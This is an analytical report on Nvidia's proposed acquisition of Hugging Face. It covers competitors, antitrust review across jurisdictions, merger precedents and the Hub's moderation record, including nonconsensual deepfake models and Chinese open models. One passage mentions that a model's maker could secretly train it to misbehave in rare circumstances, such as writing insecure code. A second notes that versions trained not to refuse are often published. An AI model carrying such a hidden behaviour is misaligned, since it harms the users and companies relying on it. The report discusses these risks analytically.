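AMD has the most at stake because it sells the closest substitute for Nvidia's data centre GPUs. On September 28, 25 days after Nvidia's announcement, AMD agreed to buy World Labs, a startup founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion in shares. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), AMD would gain a team of leading researchers and their models. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported the deal's completion on November 17. Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su.

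TweakTown's *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal is a direct answer* (2026) treats the purchase as a response to Nvidia's, but World Labs and Hugging Face do very different things. World Labs builds models of three-dimensional spaces for use in games and robots, and has no user base comparable to the Hub's 18 million. The deal is more like Nvidia's with Poolside, which also brought in people who build models. It could improve AMD's software indirectly, because researchers who have to train large models on AMD's chips will find the missing kernels before customers do. Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expects the deal to narrow Nvidia's lead "a little", which seems about right.

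AMD had already acquired software companies, including Nod.ai in 2023 and Brium in 2025, for their expertise in making models run efficiently on different chips. These smaller purchases protect AMD more than World Labs does if Hugging Face's engineers become less helpful.

Intel's position is more awkward. It worked closely with Hugging Face on Gaudi and its ordinary processors, and promoted the results in a case study (Intel, 2023). But in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the companies said they would jointly develop several generations of data centre and PC products, according to HotHardware's *AMD Expresses Confidence In AI & CPU Roadmap*. If Intel campaigned against the deal, it would be opposing a large shareholder and partner. It also has less to lose than AMD, because it sells far fewer AI accelerators.

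Qualcomm mainly needs models to run on phones and laptops, where llama.cpp matters more than transformers. Its engineers already write the code for its chips, so it depends on Hugging Face mostly to accept their changes. Nvidia earns little from phones and has no obvious reason to obstruct changes that support them. But it wants people to run models on its own PC chips, so it could benefit from reviewing Qualcomm's laptop changes slowly.

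Intel and Qualcomm also joined Google in 2024 in backing a coalition to develop an alternative to CUDA that would work on many companies' chips, according to TweakTown's *Google, Intel, Qualcomm fighting NVIDIA's dominance on AI GPUs*. The coalition's software builds on SYCL, the same language whose code took four months to catch up with gpt-oss. A shared standard removes some duplicate work, but developers still have to write and tune the kernels.

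### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both customers and competitors of Nvidia. In *Nvidia’s best customers are becoming its biggest threat*, van Rooyen (2026) sees the purchase of Hugging Face as a defence against these companies.

All three also sell services built around Hugging Face. Amazon offers ready-made software for running the Hub's models on its SageMaker service, Google does the same on its cloud, and by 2025 Microsoft listed more than 10,000 of the Hub's models in its catalogue. Customers who choose a model through these services usually pay the cloud company for the machine that runs it. If Nvidia helps the Hub grow towards Delangue's target of 100 million users, the cloud companies will rent out more machines too.

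Cloud companies could lose influence over which machines their customers rent. In *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*, Kelly (2026) reports analysts' concern that the deal could help Nvidia "shape where AI workloads are built and deployed". To persuade a customer to switch from Nvidia's GPUs to its own Trainium chips, Amazon has to show that the customer's model runs on Trainium with little effort, which Hugging Face currently helps it do.

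Google is less exposed because it writes most of its own TPU software, its largest TPU customers have expert engineers, and it has been working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. Microsoft's Maia chips mostly run Microsoft's own services and models from close partners, so few outside developers need Hugging Face to support the chips. Amazon therefore seems the most vulnerable of the three, though it can easily afford to hire people to take over the Trainium package.

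Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have said much publicly about the deal since September. They may have little to gain from a public quarrel while they are trying to get enough Nvidia GPUs. They are more likely to raise any objections privately with regulators.

### Smaller cloud and inference companies

Many smaller cloud companies run almost entirely on Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia has financed several of them. It owns shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, and in 2025 it agreed to pay until April 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. These companies would benefit if the Hub made Nvidia's hardware easier to use. Nvidia would also benefit, both as their supplier and as a shareholder in some of them.

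The arrangement also leaves them dependent on a single company. Together AI, for example, buys computing power based on Nvidia's chips, has Nvidia as an investor, and finds some of its customers through the Hub. It also competes with Hugging Face's own paid inference. If the sale closes, Nvidia will own both the Hub and that competing service. A company in this position would think hard before buying many AMD chips, even if Nvidia never brought it up.

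TensorWave, a small cloud company that rents out only AMD GPUs, has much more reason to worry. It sells to businesses that want cheaper computing and often don't employ anyone who can write a kernel. If a popular new model ran badly on AMD's chips for two months, those businesses could rent Nvidia GPUs elsewhere.

Cerebras and SambaNova design their own chips and write the software for them. They offer a fairly short list of models and adapt each one themselves, so slower work on transformers would hurt them less. Changes in how Hugging Face routes requests are a bigger threat to them.

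### Why rivals might lose little

Rivals can do much of this work without Hugging Face. The code is public under licences that let anyone copy and change it, and a chipmaker can write and publish its own kernels. PyTorch belongs to a foundation whose members include AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft as well as Nvidia. AMD already maintains the ROCm version, which Nvidia can't remove by buying Hugging Face.

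Companies that serve models to many users often run them with vLLM, a separate open-source program. vLLM's *Other AI accelerators* gives instructions for Google's TPU, Intel's Gaudi and Amazon's chips, and vLLM also supports AMD's GPUs. Nvidia wouldn't control vLLM, but vLLM relies on Hugging Face's transformers library for some tasks, such as reading a model's configuration file. Those parts of the library are the same for every chip, so it would be hard for Nvidia to slow them down for AMD alone.

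The largest buyers of rival chips need even less help. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use enough AMD GPUs to draw six gigawatts of power, and it has engineers who can write kernels for them. That order is probably worth more to AMD than the business of all the small companies that find models through the Hub. If support slowed, rivals would mainly lose smaller customers, though Nvidia is especially keen to win those.

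AI coding agents may also make rival chips easier to support. They are well suited to converting kernels from CUDA to another language because the work is tedious but has a clear test of success, since the new kernel should give the same answers as the old one and run fast. If AMD can produce a good kernel in an afternoon, it matters much less whether Hugging Face has an engineer available.

However, agents can't give AMD a copy of a model before its release. Laboratories choose which companies get early access, and they often include Hugging Face because they want its transformers library to support the model on release day. A chipmaker without early access can't start working with the model until the public can. AMD can ask the laboratories directly, and many would agree because they want cheaper chips, but a three-person startup with a new accelerator would struggle more to get an answer.

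AMD would still rely on Hugging Face to deliver some of its code. The two companies are putting AMD's tuned kernels on the Hub so that the transformers library can download and use them directly. AMD could distribute the same files from its own website, but developers would then have to know about them and install them separately.

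## Regulatory approval and the path to closing

As of December 4, 2026, regulators had not cleared the sale. The US Department of Justice is looking into the deal, and it isn't clear whether Nvidia has also filed with regulators in Brussels, London or Beijing. The best chance for AMD and other rivals to get enforceable protection is before the sale closes, because regulators can attach conditions to their approval.

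### The American review

Nvidia has to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the purchase. One of the two agencies then takes the case and has 30 days to study the companies' documents and call their customers and competitors. If the agency needs longer, Nvidia can withdraw and refile its notification, which restarts the 30 days.

An agency that is still worried can issue a second request, a demand for internal emails, sales data and other records that can total millions of pages. The companies can't close the deal until 30 days after both have complied, and complying usually takes months. To block a merger, the Justice Department has to persuade a federal judge that it may substantially lessen competition.

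Reuters broke the news of the Justice Department's inquiry on October 28, citing two people familiar with it. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026). The department declined to comment beyond saying that "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, remained a priority.

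The inquiry is normal for a $12.9 billion purchase by the world's most valuable company, and it doesn't mean that the department plans to sue. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), published the day after the Reuters story, noted that the department had not publicly issued a second request or a challenge, and took this as a sign that it was still only asking questions. That may be too optimistic, because agencies keep second requests confidential and outsiders usually learn of one only if the companies disclose it. Buyers often file within about a month of signing. If Nvidia did, the department may well have decided by now whether to issue a second request.

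The questions are also part of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the Reuters report, lists several other deals under examination, including Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. That deal raised the same worry on a smaller scale, and Nvidia made the same promise to keep access open.

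Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If the department found good evidence of this, it would have reason to doubt Nvidia's assurances about Hugging Face.

Another question is whether Nvidia designed the Groq licence to avoid a merger review. PYMNTS, citing the New York Times, reports that the department could impose a financial penalty but is unlikely to try to reverse the Groq deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day, or only about $19 million for a full year.

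### Hugging Face's sales and the European thresholds

The European Commission automatically reviews a merger only if the companies' sales are large enough. Nvidia easily meets its part of every test, so an automatic review depends on Hugging Face's sales. Under the main test, Hugging Face would need more than €250 million in EU sales. A second test lowers this to €100 million, but Hugging Face would also need more than €25 million in each of at least three member countries.

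Hugging Face doesn't publish its sales by country, so the table assumes that all its customers are in the EU, which gives the highest possible figure for EU sales. It uses Sacra's revenue estimates and an exchange rate of $1.13 to the euro, roughly the average for 2025.

| Hugging Face's worldwide sales | In euros | Above €250 million? | Above €100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable total for 2025, $67 million | €59 million | No | No |
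| Annual pace at the end of 2025, $81 million | €72 million | No | No |
| Annual pace in August 2026, $150 million | €133 million | No | Yes |

(The 2025 total is the midpoint between the annual pace at the start of the year and the pace at the end.)

Only the August figure passes either limit, and it probably wouldn't count, because the Commission normally uses the last full year of audited accounts. The August figure also rests on the unrealistic assumption that Hugging Face has no American customers. If a third of its sales were European, those sales would come to only €44 million even at the August pace. Despite its multibillion-dollar price, Hugging Face therefore almost certainly falls below the EU thresholds.

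National authorities could still refer the deal to the European Commission. Germany can review a purchase worth more than €400 million if the company being bought has substantial activities there, even with little revenue. Austria has a similar rule with a €200 million threshold. Germany introduced its rule in 2017, largely because Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp had fallen below the country's turnover threshold. Like WhatsApp, Hugging Face has millions of users who pay nothing.

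Italy, Denmark, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries can review some mergers that fall below their usual thresholds. Any member country with the power to review a merger can ask the European Commission to take over the review. The EU's highest court limited these referrals in September 2024, when it ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Nvidia could also request a single review by the Commission if at least three member countries had the power to review the deal, which might be easier than dealing with each country separately.

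### Britain and China

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority could probably review the purchase too. Since January 2025, it has been able to examine a merger if one company supplies at least a third of some product in the UK and has British sales above £350 million, and the other company has some connection to the country. Nvidia very likely meets the first part through its GPUs, and Hugging Face has many British users. Companies don't have to notify the authority, but it can open an investigation up to four months after a deal closes and becomes public.

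China normally requires companies to notify its market regulator of a merger only if at least two of them each have Chinese sales of more than 800 million yuan, or about $110 million. Hugging Face's worldwide sales in 2025 were lower than that, and users in mainland China have had trouble reaching its site since 2023. But the regulator can also order companies to notify it of smaller deals. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Qualcomm for completing its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Autotalks without a filing the regulator had demanded.

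China has an interest in this deal because Alibaba and other Chinese companies distribute their models abroad through the Hub. The Chinese government couldn't stop an American company from buying another one, but it could make business in China difficult for Nvidia.

### What a regulator would have to show

Most mergers that regulators block are between direct competitors, where customers lose a choice. Nvidia and Hugging Face mainly operate at different stages of the same supply chain. Regulators therefore have to ask whether Nvidia could use the Hub to put other chipmakers at a disadvantage, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether customers would be worse off. The European Commission set out these three steps in its 2008 guidelines on such mergers.

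Nvidia would have at least some ability to disadvantage rival chipmakers, because it would control the Hub's default settings and how much time engineers spend supporting competing chips. Its lawyers would argue that the code is public and that AMD can write its own code.

Whether Nvidia would profit from favouring its own chips depends partly on whether extra chip sales would make up for the revenue Hugging Face lost. Suppose Hugging Face lost every paying customer and all $150 million of its annual revenue. At its latest profit margin of 56%, Nvidia could make up the loss with $268 million of extra chip sales, or 0.06% of its annual sales.

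Nvidia might lose less from driving developers away from the Hub than is usually assumed, because those who moved to another site would still need accelerators and would probably keep using Nvidia's. That would weaken Nvidia's better defence, which is that it would also lose the chip sales the Hub brings it indirectly.

The third step is the hardest for a regulator because the companies that buy most of the world's accelerators employ their own engineers and don't choose chips based on the Hub's recommendations. A regulator could more easily show harm to startups and smaller businesses, but it would have to persuade a court that this harm affected competition in a meaningful part of the chip market.

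American judges have often been sceptical of such cases. In 2018 a judge let AT&T buy Time Warner, partly because Time Warner's Turner channels had offered competing television distributors arbitration over prices. In 2023 another judge refused to halt Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, after Microsoft had signed ten-year contracts to supply the game Call of Duty to competing services, including Nvidia's. But later that year an appeals court largely accepted the Federal Trade Commission's case against Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail.

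Nvidia could copy Microsoft and offer AMD, Intel and the cloud companies long contracts guaranteeing equal treatment on the Hub. The contracts would weaken the government's case, and rivals could enforce them in court.

### Arm, Run:ai and Mellanox

Nvidia's three best-known merger reviews had three different results.

| Company | Announced | Ended | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | March 2019 | April 2020 | 13 months | Completed, with conditions in China |
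| Arm | September 2020 | February 2022 | 17 months | Abandoned |
| Run:ai | April 2024 | December 2024 | 8 months | Completed, without conditions in the EU |

Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm is the most worrying precedent for this deal. Arm licenses chip designs to almost the whole industry, including Nvidia's competitors, and had a reputation for neutrality much like Hugging Face's. Nvidia promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone, but Britain's competition authority concluded in 2021 that such promises would not resolve its concerns. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal that December, and the companies abandoned it two months later.

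The commission argued that Nvidia could limit rivals' access to Arm's technology. It also objected that Nvidia would see confidential plans that other chipmakers shared with Arm. The second concern applies directly to Hugging Face, because AMD lent it an unreleased accelerator and Nvidia could use the Hub's logs to see what rival chipmakers' customers are doing.

The first concern, which stopped the Arm deal, applies much less to Hugging Face. A company that had built its phones or servers around Arm's designs needed Arm's permission to use them and couldn't replace them without years of work. Anyone can copy Hugging Face's transformers library without permission. Regulators could still ask for a barrier between Hugging Face's staff and Nvidia's chip teams.

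Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai shows how the European Commission can come to review the acquisition of a small company. The Israeli startup, which Nvidia bought for a reported $700 million, makes software that divides work among GPUs, and its sales were far below the EU's merger review thresholds. Italy called the deal in and referred it to the Commission. The Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data centre GPUs but approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. It found that competing software could remain compatible with Nvidia's chips and that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai. Nvidia challenged the referral in court even after winning approval.

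In 2024, a Reuters story carried by NDTV reported that the US Justice Department was also examining whether Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai would tighten the company's grip on AI computing. The department didn't stop the sale, but two years later the deal is still part of its wider investigation.

The Commission's reasons for approving Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai would be harder to apply to Hugging Face. Run:ai was one of several suppliers and had no strong position in its market, while the Hub is the leading site of its kind. But Run:ai's software was closer to Nvidia's main business, because customers used it to control the GPUs themselves.

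Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox is the closest precedent for the conditions regulators might set on this deal. The European Commission approved that purchase unconditionally, but in 2020 China's regulator required Nvidia to keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms, not to force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together, and to keep its products working with those of other companies. Nvidia also had to keep some of Mellanox's communication software open source. A regulator could impose nearly the same conditions on the Hub.

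In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions. The finding may be less damaging than it looks, because the regulator didn't explain which conditions Nvidia had broken or how, and it made the announcement during trade talks with the United States. American export controls had also stopped Nvidia from selling some of its best chips in China, so it couldn't have supplied that market normally. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

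The Mellanox case is weak evidence that Nvidia breaks its commitments. It is better evidence that behavioural commitments can remain in force for years and give a government leverage in an unrelated dispute. Nvidia may therefore be reluctant to make more of them to China.

### Losing a company with French founders

European politicians have worried more about losing another successful technology company to an American buyer than about chip competition. Hugging Face has always been an American company, but its founders and many of its staff are French, and it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Before Nvidia confirmed the purchase, France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, described it as a wake-up call. He warned that if Europe couldn't provide enough capital for its leading companies, "they're going to go and find the capital elsewhere".

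Euronews' *Le rachat de Hugging Face par NVIDIA peut-il renforcer la souveraineté IA* (2026) predicted strong regulatory concern in the EU because of the deal's size and its effect on Europe's control over its own AI. In a merger review, the Commission can object to a loss of competition, but it can't block a sale because the founders are French or because Europe wants a large AI company of its own.

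France has a separate power to screen foreign investments in critical technologies, including AI. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026), an essay on the blog qiaeru.com, argues that this power is nearly useless here because it covers only companies incorporated under French law. The Hub, the brand and the parent company are American, so the finance ministry could at best examine the Paris subsidiary. The essay notes that when the government was asked in 2025 how it would keep the French AI company Mistral from a foreign buyer, it pointed to the same power.

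The essay is right about the law but may underestimate how much pressure a ministry can exert through a subsidiary. In 2023 France blocked the American company Flowserve from acquiring two French subsidiaries of Velan, a Canadian maker of industrial valves, and Flowserve abandoned the whole purchase. But one of those subsidiaries supplied parts for French nuclear submarines, and it would be much harder to argue that a software office in Paris is as sensitive. If France intervened at all, it would more plausibly ask Nvidia to keep research jobs in the country, and it could ask the same for Pollen Robotics in Bordeaux.

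Blocking the sale also wouldn't make Europe much less dependent on Nvidia. According to the essay, Mistral's own "sovereign" computing service runs on 18,000 Nvidia chips. France's competition authority has been investigating Nvidia separately, and that case may matter more to European chip buyers than who owns the Hub.

### Huang's resignation and return

*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Huang, who had negotiated the deal, resigned on November 12 while regulators were reviewing it, and that the board later reinstated him.

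Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reports that Delangue, writing on X, called it a really sad day and promised that Hugging Face would fight even harder for open-source AI. His post gave no assurance about the sale. Begeek found no new comment on the deal's progress or on any contact between Hugging Face and Kress, the interim chief executive.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 23 to reinstate Huang, six days after its chairman had ruled out his return. The reinstatement took effect immediately, and Nvidia said in its announcement that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Kress remained chief financial officer. It isn't clear whether Delangue commented on Huang's return at the time.

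By early December he was saying that the leadership changes had not derailed the plan, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't say where he made the remark. He has a strong incentive to reassure his staff and customers, but he would also be among the first to know if Nvidia had tried to delay. The same article dates Huang's return to work to December 1, which seems inconsistent with Nvidia's announcement.

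Huang's return removes one doubt about Nvidia's promises, since the person who made them will probably be in charge when the sale closes. But his position is less secure than it was in September. The board's investigation is continuing, and Nolan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Neither is about Hugging Face, but either could force another change in leadership.

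The episode may matter more for the American review. President Trump took credit for persuading the board and wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership at Nvidia. A lawsuit challenging one of Huang's largest acquisitions would now be awkward for Trump's Justice Department. In October, before the resignation, Wallstreetcn reported no sign that Trump was personally involved in the Nvidia investigation. Career staff usually run such cases.

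Politics can still affect how antitrust reviews end. In 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of the networking company Juniper shortly before trial, then fired two senior antitrust officials after an internal dispute over the settlement. Trump's support for Huang probably makes a lawsuit less likely and a settlement more likely, but it doesn't protect Nvidia in Europe or China. It could strengthen the European argument that the Hub's new owner would be too close to Washington.

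Nvidia's timetable seems achievable if the main regulators keep their reviews short or agree on conditions quickly. A second request issued in early December could take four months to answer, and the companies could still close in May 2027 after the further 30-day wait. A trial would almost certainly delay the sale past the end of June.

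## Who decides what the Hub may carry

If the sale closes, Nvidia will be able to remove any model, dataset or application from the Hub. Hugging Face already reserves the right to delete content or close an account at any time without giving a reason, according to *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a page on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas. Users' agreement is with Hugging Face, Inc., which Nvidia would own, so Nvidia could use this power from the first day without changing the terms.

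Nvidia has promised that people will keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. This promise can't be entirely literal, because Hugging Face already bans a lot of content, and Nvidia would have final authority over what to ban once the acquisition closes.

### Rules, gates and scans

Hugging Face's content policy bans malicious code, harassment, nonconsensual sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and anything unlawful. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the penalties, which include disabling the content and suspending the account. Uploaders can dispute a decision by email or through a certified outside body. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) describes a milder penalty, unranking, which presumably leaves a model online but makes it harder to find. A developer might never learn that Hugging Face had unranked a model, but would soon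 notice if it disappeared.

Hugging Face's staff rely heavily on users to report problems. The company's *Moderation* page says that reporting a model opens a public discussion about it. That works well for a wrong licence, but a woman who reports a model that makes nude pictures of her draws attention to it. The company also takes reports by email.

Model makers can restrict access themselves. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes a system in which a person who wants the files must give the maker a username and email address, and the maker can ask for more information. The maker approves requests automatically or one at a time and can withdraw access later. Withdrawing access prevents new downloads, but the person keeps any copies they already have.

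Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malicious code, partly with tools from outside security firms such as Protect AI, and shows the results on the model's page. The scans matter because weights stored in an older format, Python's pickle, can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores weights without any code.

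A scan protects the person who downloads the file. It doesn't test what the model can do, so a model that can produce good instructions for making a weapon would pass. The model card and the displayed licence are no safeguard either, because the model's maker supplies both.

### Two decisions by the founders

The Hub had hardly any rules for models in its first years, and the founders handled difficult cases themselves. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there.

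Three days after the model went online, Delangue wrote that Kilcher's experiments were "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was still willing to keep the model on the Hub if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people use it without technical skill. His staff eventually blocked access completely. They had no content policy to apply, and the one the company published that August set no standards for models. Hugging Face did not extend its list of banned content to models until June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a "core value".

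Gorwa and Veale point out that a site can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. The maker's intention is the easiest to check, since the name and description often reveal it. Judging a model by what it could do is much harder, because almost any good image generator can produce abusive pictures.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing, but similar models of President Biden stayed online. One of the company's founders removed a Xi model himself, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. He said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of the software behind the model, and that Hugging Face banned impersonation without consent.

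404 Media asked whether Hugging Face was treating Xi more favourably than Biden, because the company had confirmed only weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. The founder's reasons applied equally to the Biden models, although perhaps nobody had complained about those. Hugging Face also had an obvious interest in pleasing Beijing.

After the deal closes, Hugging Face's staff would probably still handle routine reports. But the founders would be Nvidia employees, and a dispute about China's president would almost certainly reach Nvidia's lawyers. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has been in trouble with the market regulator there, so it would have more to gain from removing the model than Hugging Face did. The companies don't seem to have announced any outside body to decide or review such cases.

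### Sexual deepfakes

Hugging Face's record is weakest on sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site for image models. Civitai banned such models in May 2025 after payment processors pressed it to act.

Its users responded by copying more than 5,000 of the banned models to the Hub under uninformative names, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July. When a journalist sent Hugging Face links to some of the worst models, the company removed only some of them and left the main uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

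Hugging Face could have found many of the copies automatically. Researchers had a list of the files Civitai had deleted, with a hash for each, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so comparing hashes would have caught exact copies even if they had been renamed, but not files that had been altered even slightly.

A year later, the research group AI Forensics tested image-editing Spaces, which are small web applications on the Hub. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine top-ranked tools undressed a clothed woman in an AI-generated test picture. Only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

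The group also set up its own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These figures can't represent Hub users in general, because people looking for an unmoderated image editor are an unusual group. But the researchers hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, so such requests were evidently easy to attract.

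Two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue for an explanation. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but had said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will make such images. Hugging Face could remove the worst Spaces by testing them regularly, even if it can't filter every request or scan every output.

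Spaces should be easy to moderate because they run on machines that Hugging Face controls. When the company shuts one down, every visitor loses access at once. If the sale closes, Nvidia will own the service that runs these tools, in some cases on Nvidia GPUs that developers use for free.

Governments have had some success in pressing Hugging Face to act. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, warned the company that Australians were using models from the Hub to make child abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require all account holders to reduce the risk that their uploads could be used to produce child abuse or pro-terror material. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the company fails to enforce these terms. That is about a fifth of Hugging Face's annualized revenue, but Nvidia earns as much in little more than an hour, so it would probably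 worry more about the publicity than the fine.

The European Commission said it was examining the AI Forensics findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). The EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only above 45 million monthly users in the bloc. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it appears to be well below that threshold.

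### What Nvidia warned investors about

In its 8-K, Nvidia warns much more about government restrictions than about deepfakes. According to The Energy Mag's summary, Nvidia says that some groups are lobbying for stricter controls on open-source AI and that many of the most important open models come from China. It says new limits on distributing or using such models could therefore hurt both Hugging Face's operations and Nvidia's results.

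Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings aren't forecasts. Hugging Face is too small for its losses to matter much to Nvidia. The larger risk for Nvidia is that it would lose chip sales if the government banned the best free models.

The government can also put pressure on Nvidia through its chip exports. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 accelerator to China (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, 30 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue.

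Suppose an official asks Nvidia to remove a Chinese model from the Hub while Nvidia is waiting for an export licence. No law bans the model, and the official makes no threat. If Hugging Face were still independent, it could refuse, and the official would have little leverage over it. Nvidia's executives would find it hard to justify to shareholders risking billions in chip sales for one free model, so they might remove it even before anyone asked.

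Civitai changed its rules under similar pressure. The payment processors had no authority over image models, but the site needed them to process its customers' payments.

Nvidia could also resist pressure that would overwhelm a 700-person company. It has far more money for lawyers, and Huang has influence with the president. Nvidia would probably use that influence against a broad ban, which could reduce its chip sales, but it would have much less reason to defend a single unpopular model.

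China could apply pressure in the opposite direction. Hugging Face has little business in China to lose, but if Nvidia removed Qwen at Washington's request, Chinese officials could reopen the Mellanox case or discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

### Chinese models and Congress

Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and those from American companies about 16%, according to Longpre and colleagues, whose data end in August 2025. Both figures exclude copies that community accounts repackaged, so they understate how much people used the original makers' work. Chinese models are even more prominent as starting points for other developers, mainly because of Qwen.

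Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have spent much of 2026 investigating American companies that use these models. Their investigation, which includes Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, began on April 29 (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairmen conceded that Chinese models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

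The House chairmen published a report on November 20. They called US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take companies years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

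The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If Airbnb sends customers' messages to a service run by a Chinese company, that company receives the messages. If Airbnb downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the model cannot send anything to China by itself. It may still give censored answers about Chinese politics, or its maker may have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code. Such hidden training is hard to rule out, even for a company that has the weights.

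The chairmen's proposal would restrict contractors, but it wouldn't force Nvidia to delete anything. Contractors would need to know which models were Chinese, which can be hard to tell. An American company can fine-tune Qwen and publish the result under a new name, and the link to the original appears only if the company fills in the model card correctly. Nvidia has also built models on Qwen, including its OpenReasoning-Nemotron family in 2025, and officials would have to decide whether those counted as Chinese.

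Nvidia could help by checking where models came from and labelling them. Contractors would probably welcome the labels, but Nvidia would have a conflict of interest in writing them because it wants the same customers to choose its own Nemotron models. It also profits when people run Qwen on its GPUs, which gives it some reason to be fair.

A ban on distribution would have a much larger effect. Nvidia would have to remove the Chinese models or block Americans from downloading them, and then decide what to do about well over 100,000 derivatives. Hugging Face could challenge the ban in court by arguing that publishing weights is protected speech, a question American courts haven't settled. But after the acquisition closes, it would need approval to sue from Nvidia, which depends on the same government for its export licences.

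### Checks before publication

After release, the maker of a closed model can still add filters or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Deleted files can also quickly reappear on another site, as the Civitai models did.

Publication is one of the few points at which anyone can stop a dangerous open model from spreading. The maker is in the best position to act because it can test the model for months. President Trump also signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a framework for US officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026)). The Hub has no comparable waiting period, and a developer can normally make a model public within minutes.

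Hugging Face couldn't examine every upload closely. The Hub grew by more than a million models in the year to August 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 90 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is far too short to tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

But very few uploads need that kind of examination. Most are small models, compressed copies or minor adaptations. Hugging Face could hold back only the most capable new models for a week or two while specialists tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The specialists would also have to test a version of each model trained not to refuse requests, because other developers often publish one soon after release.

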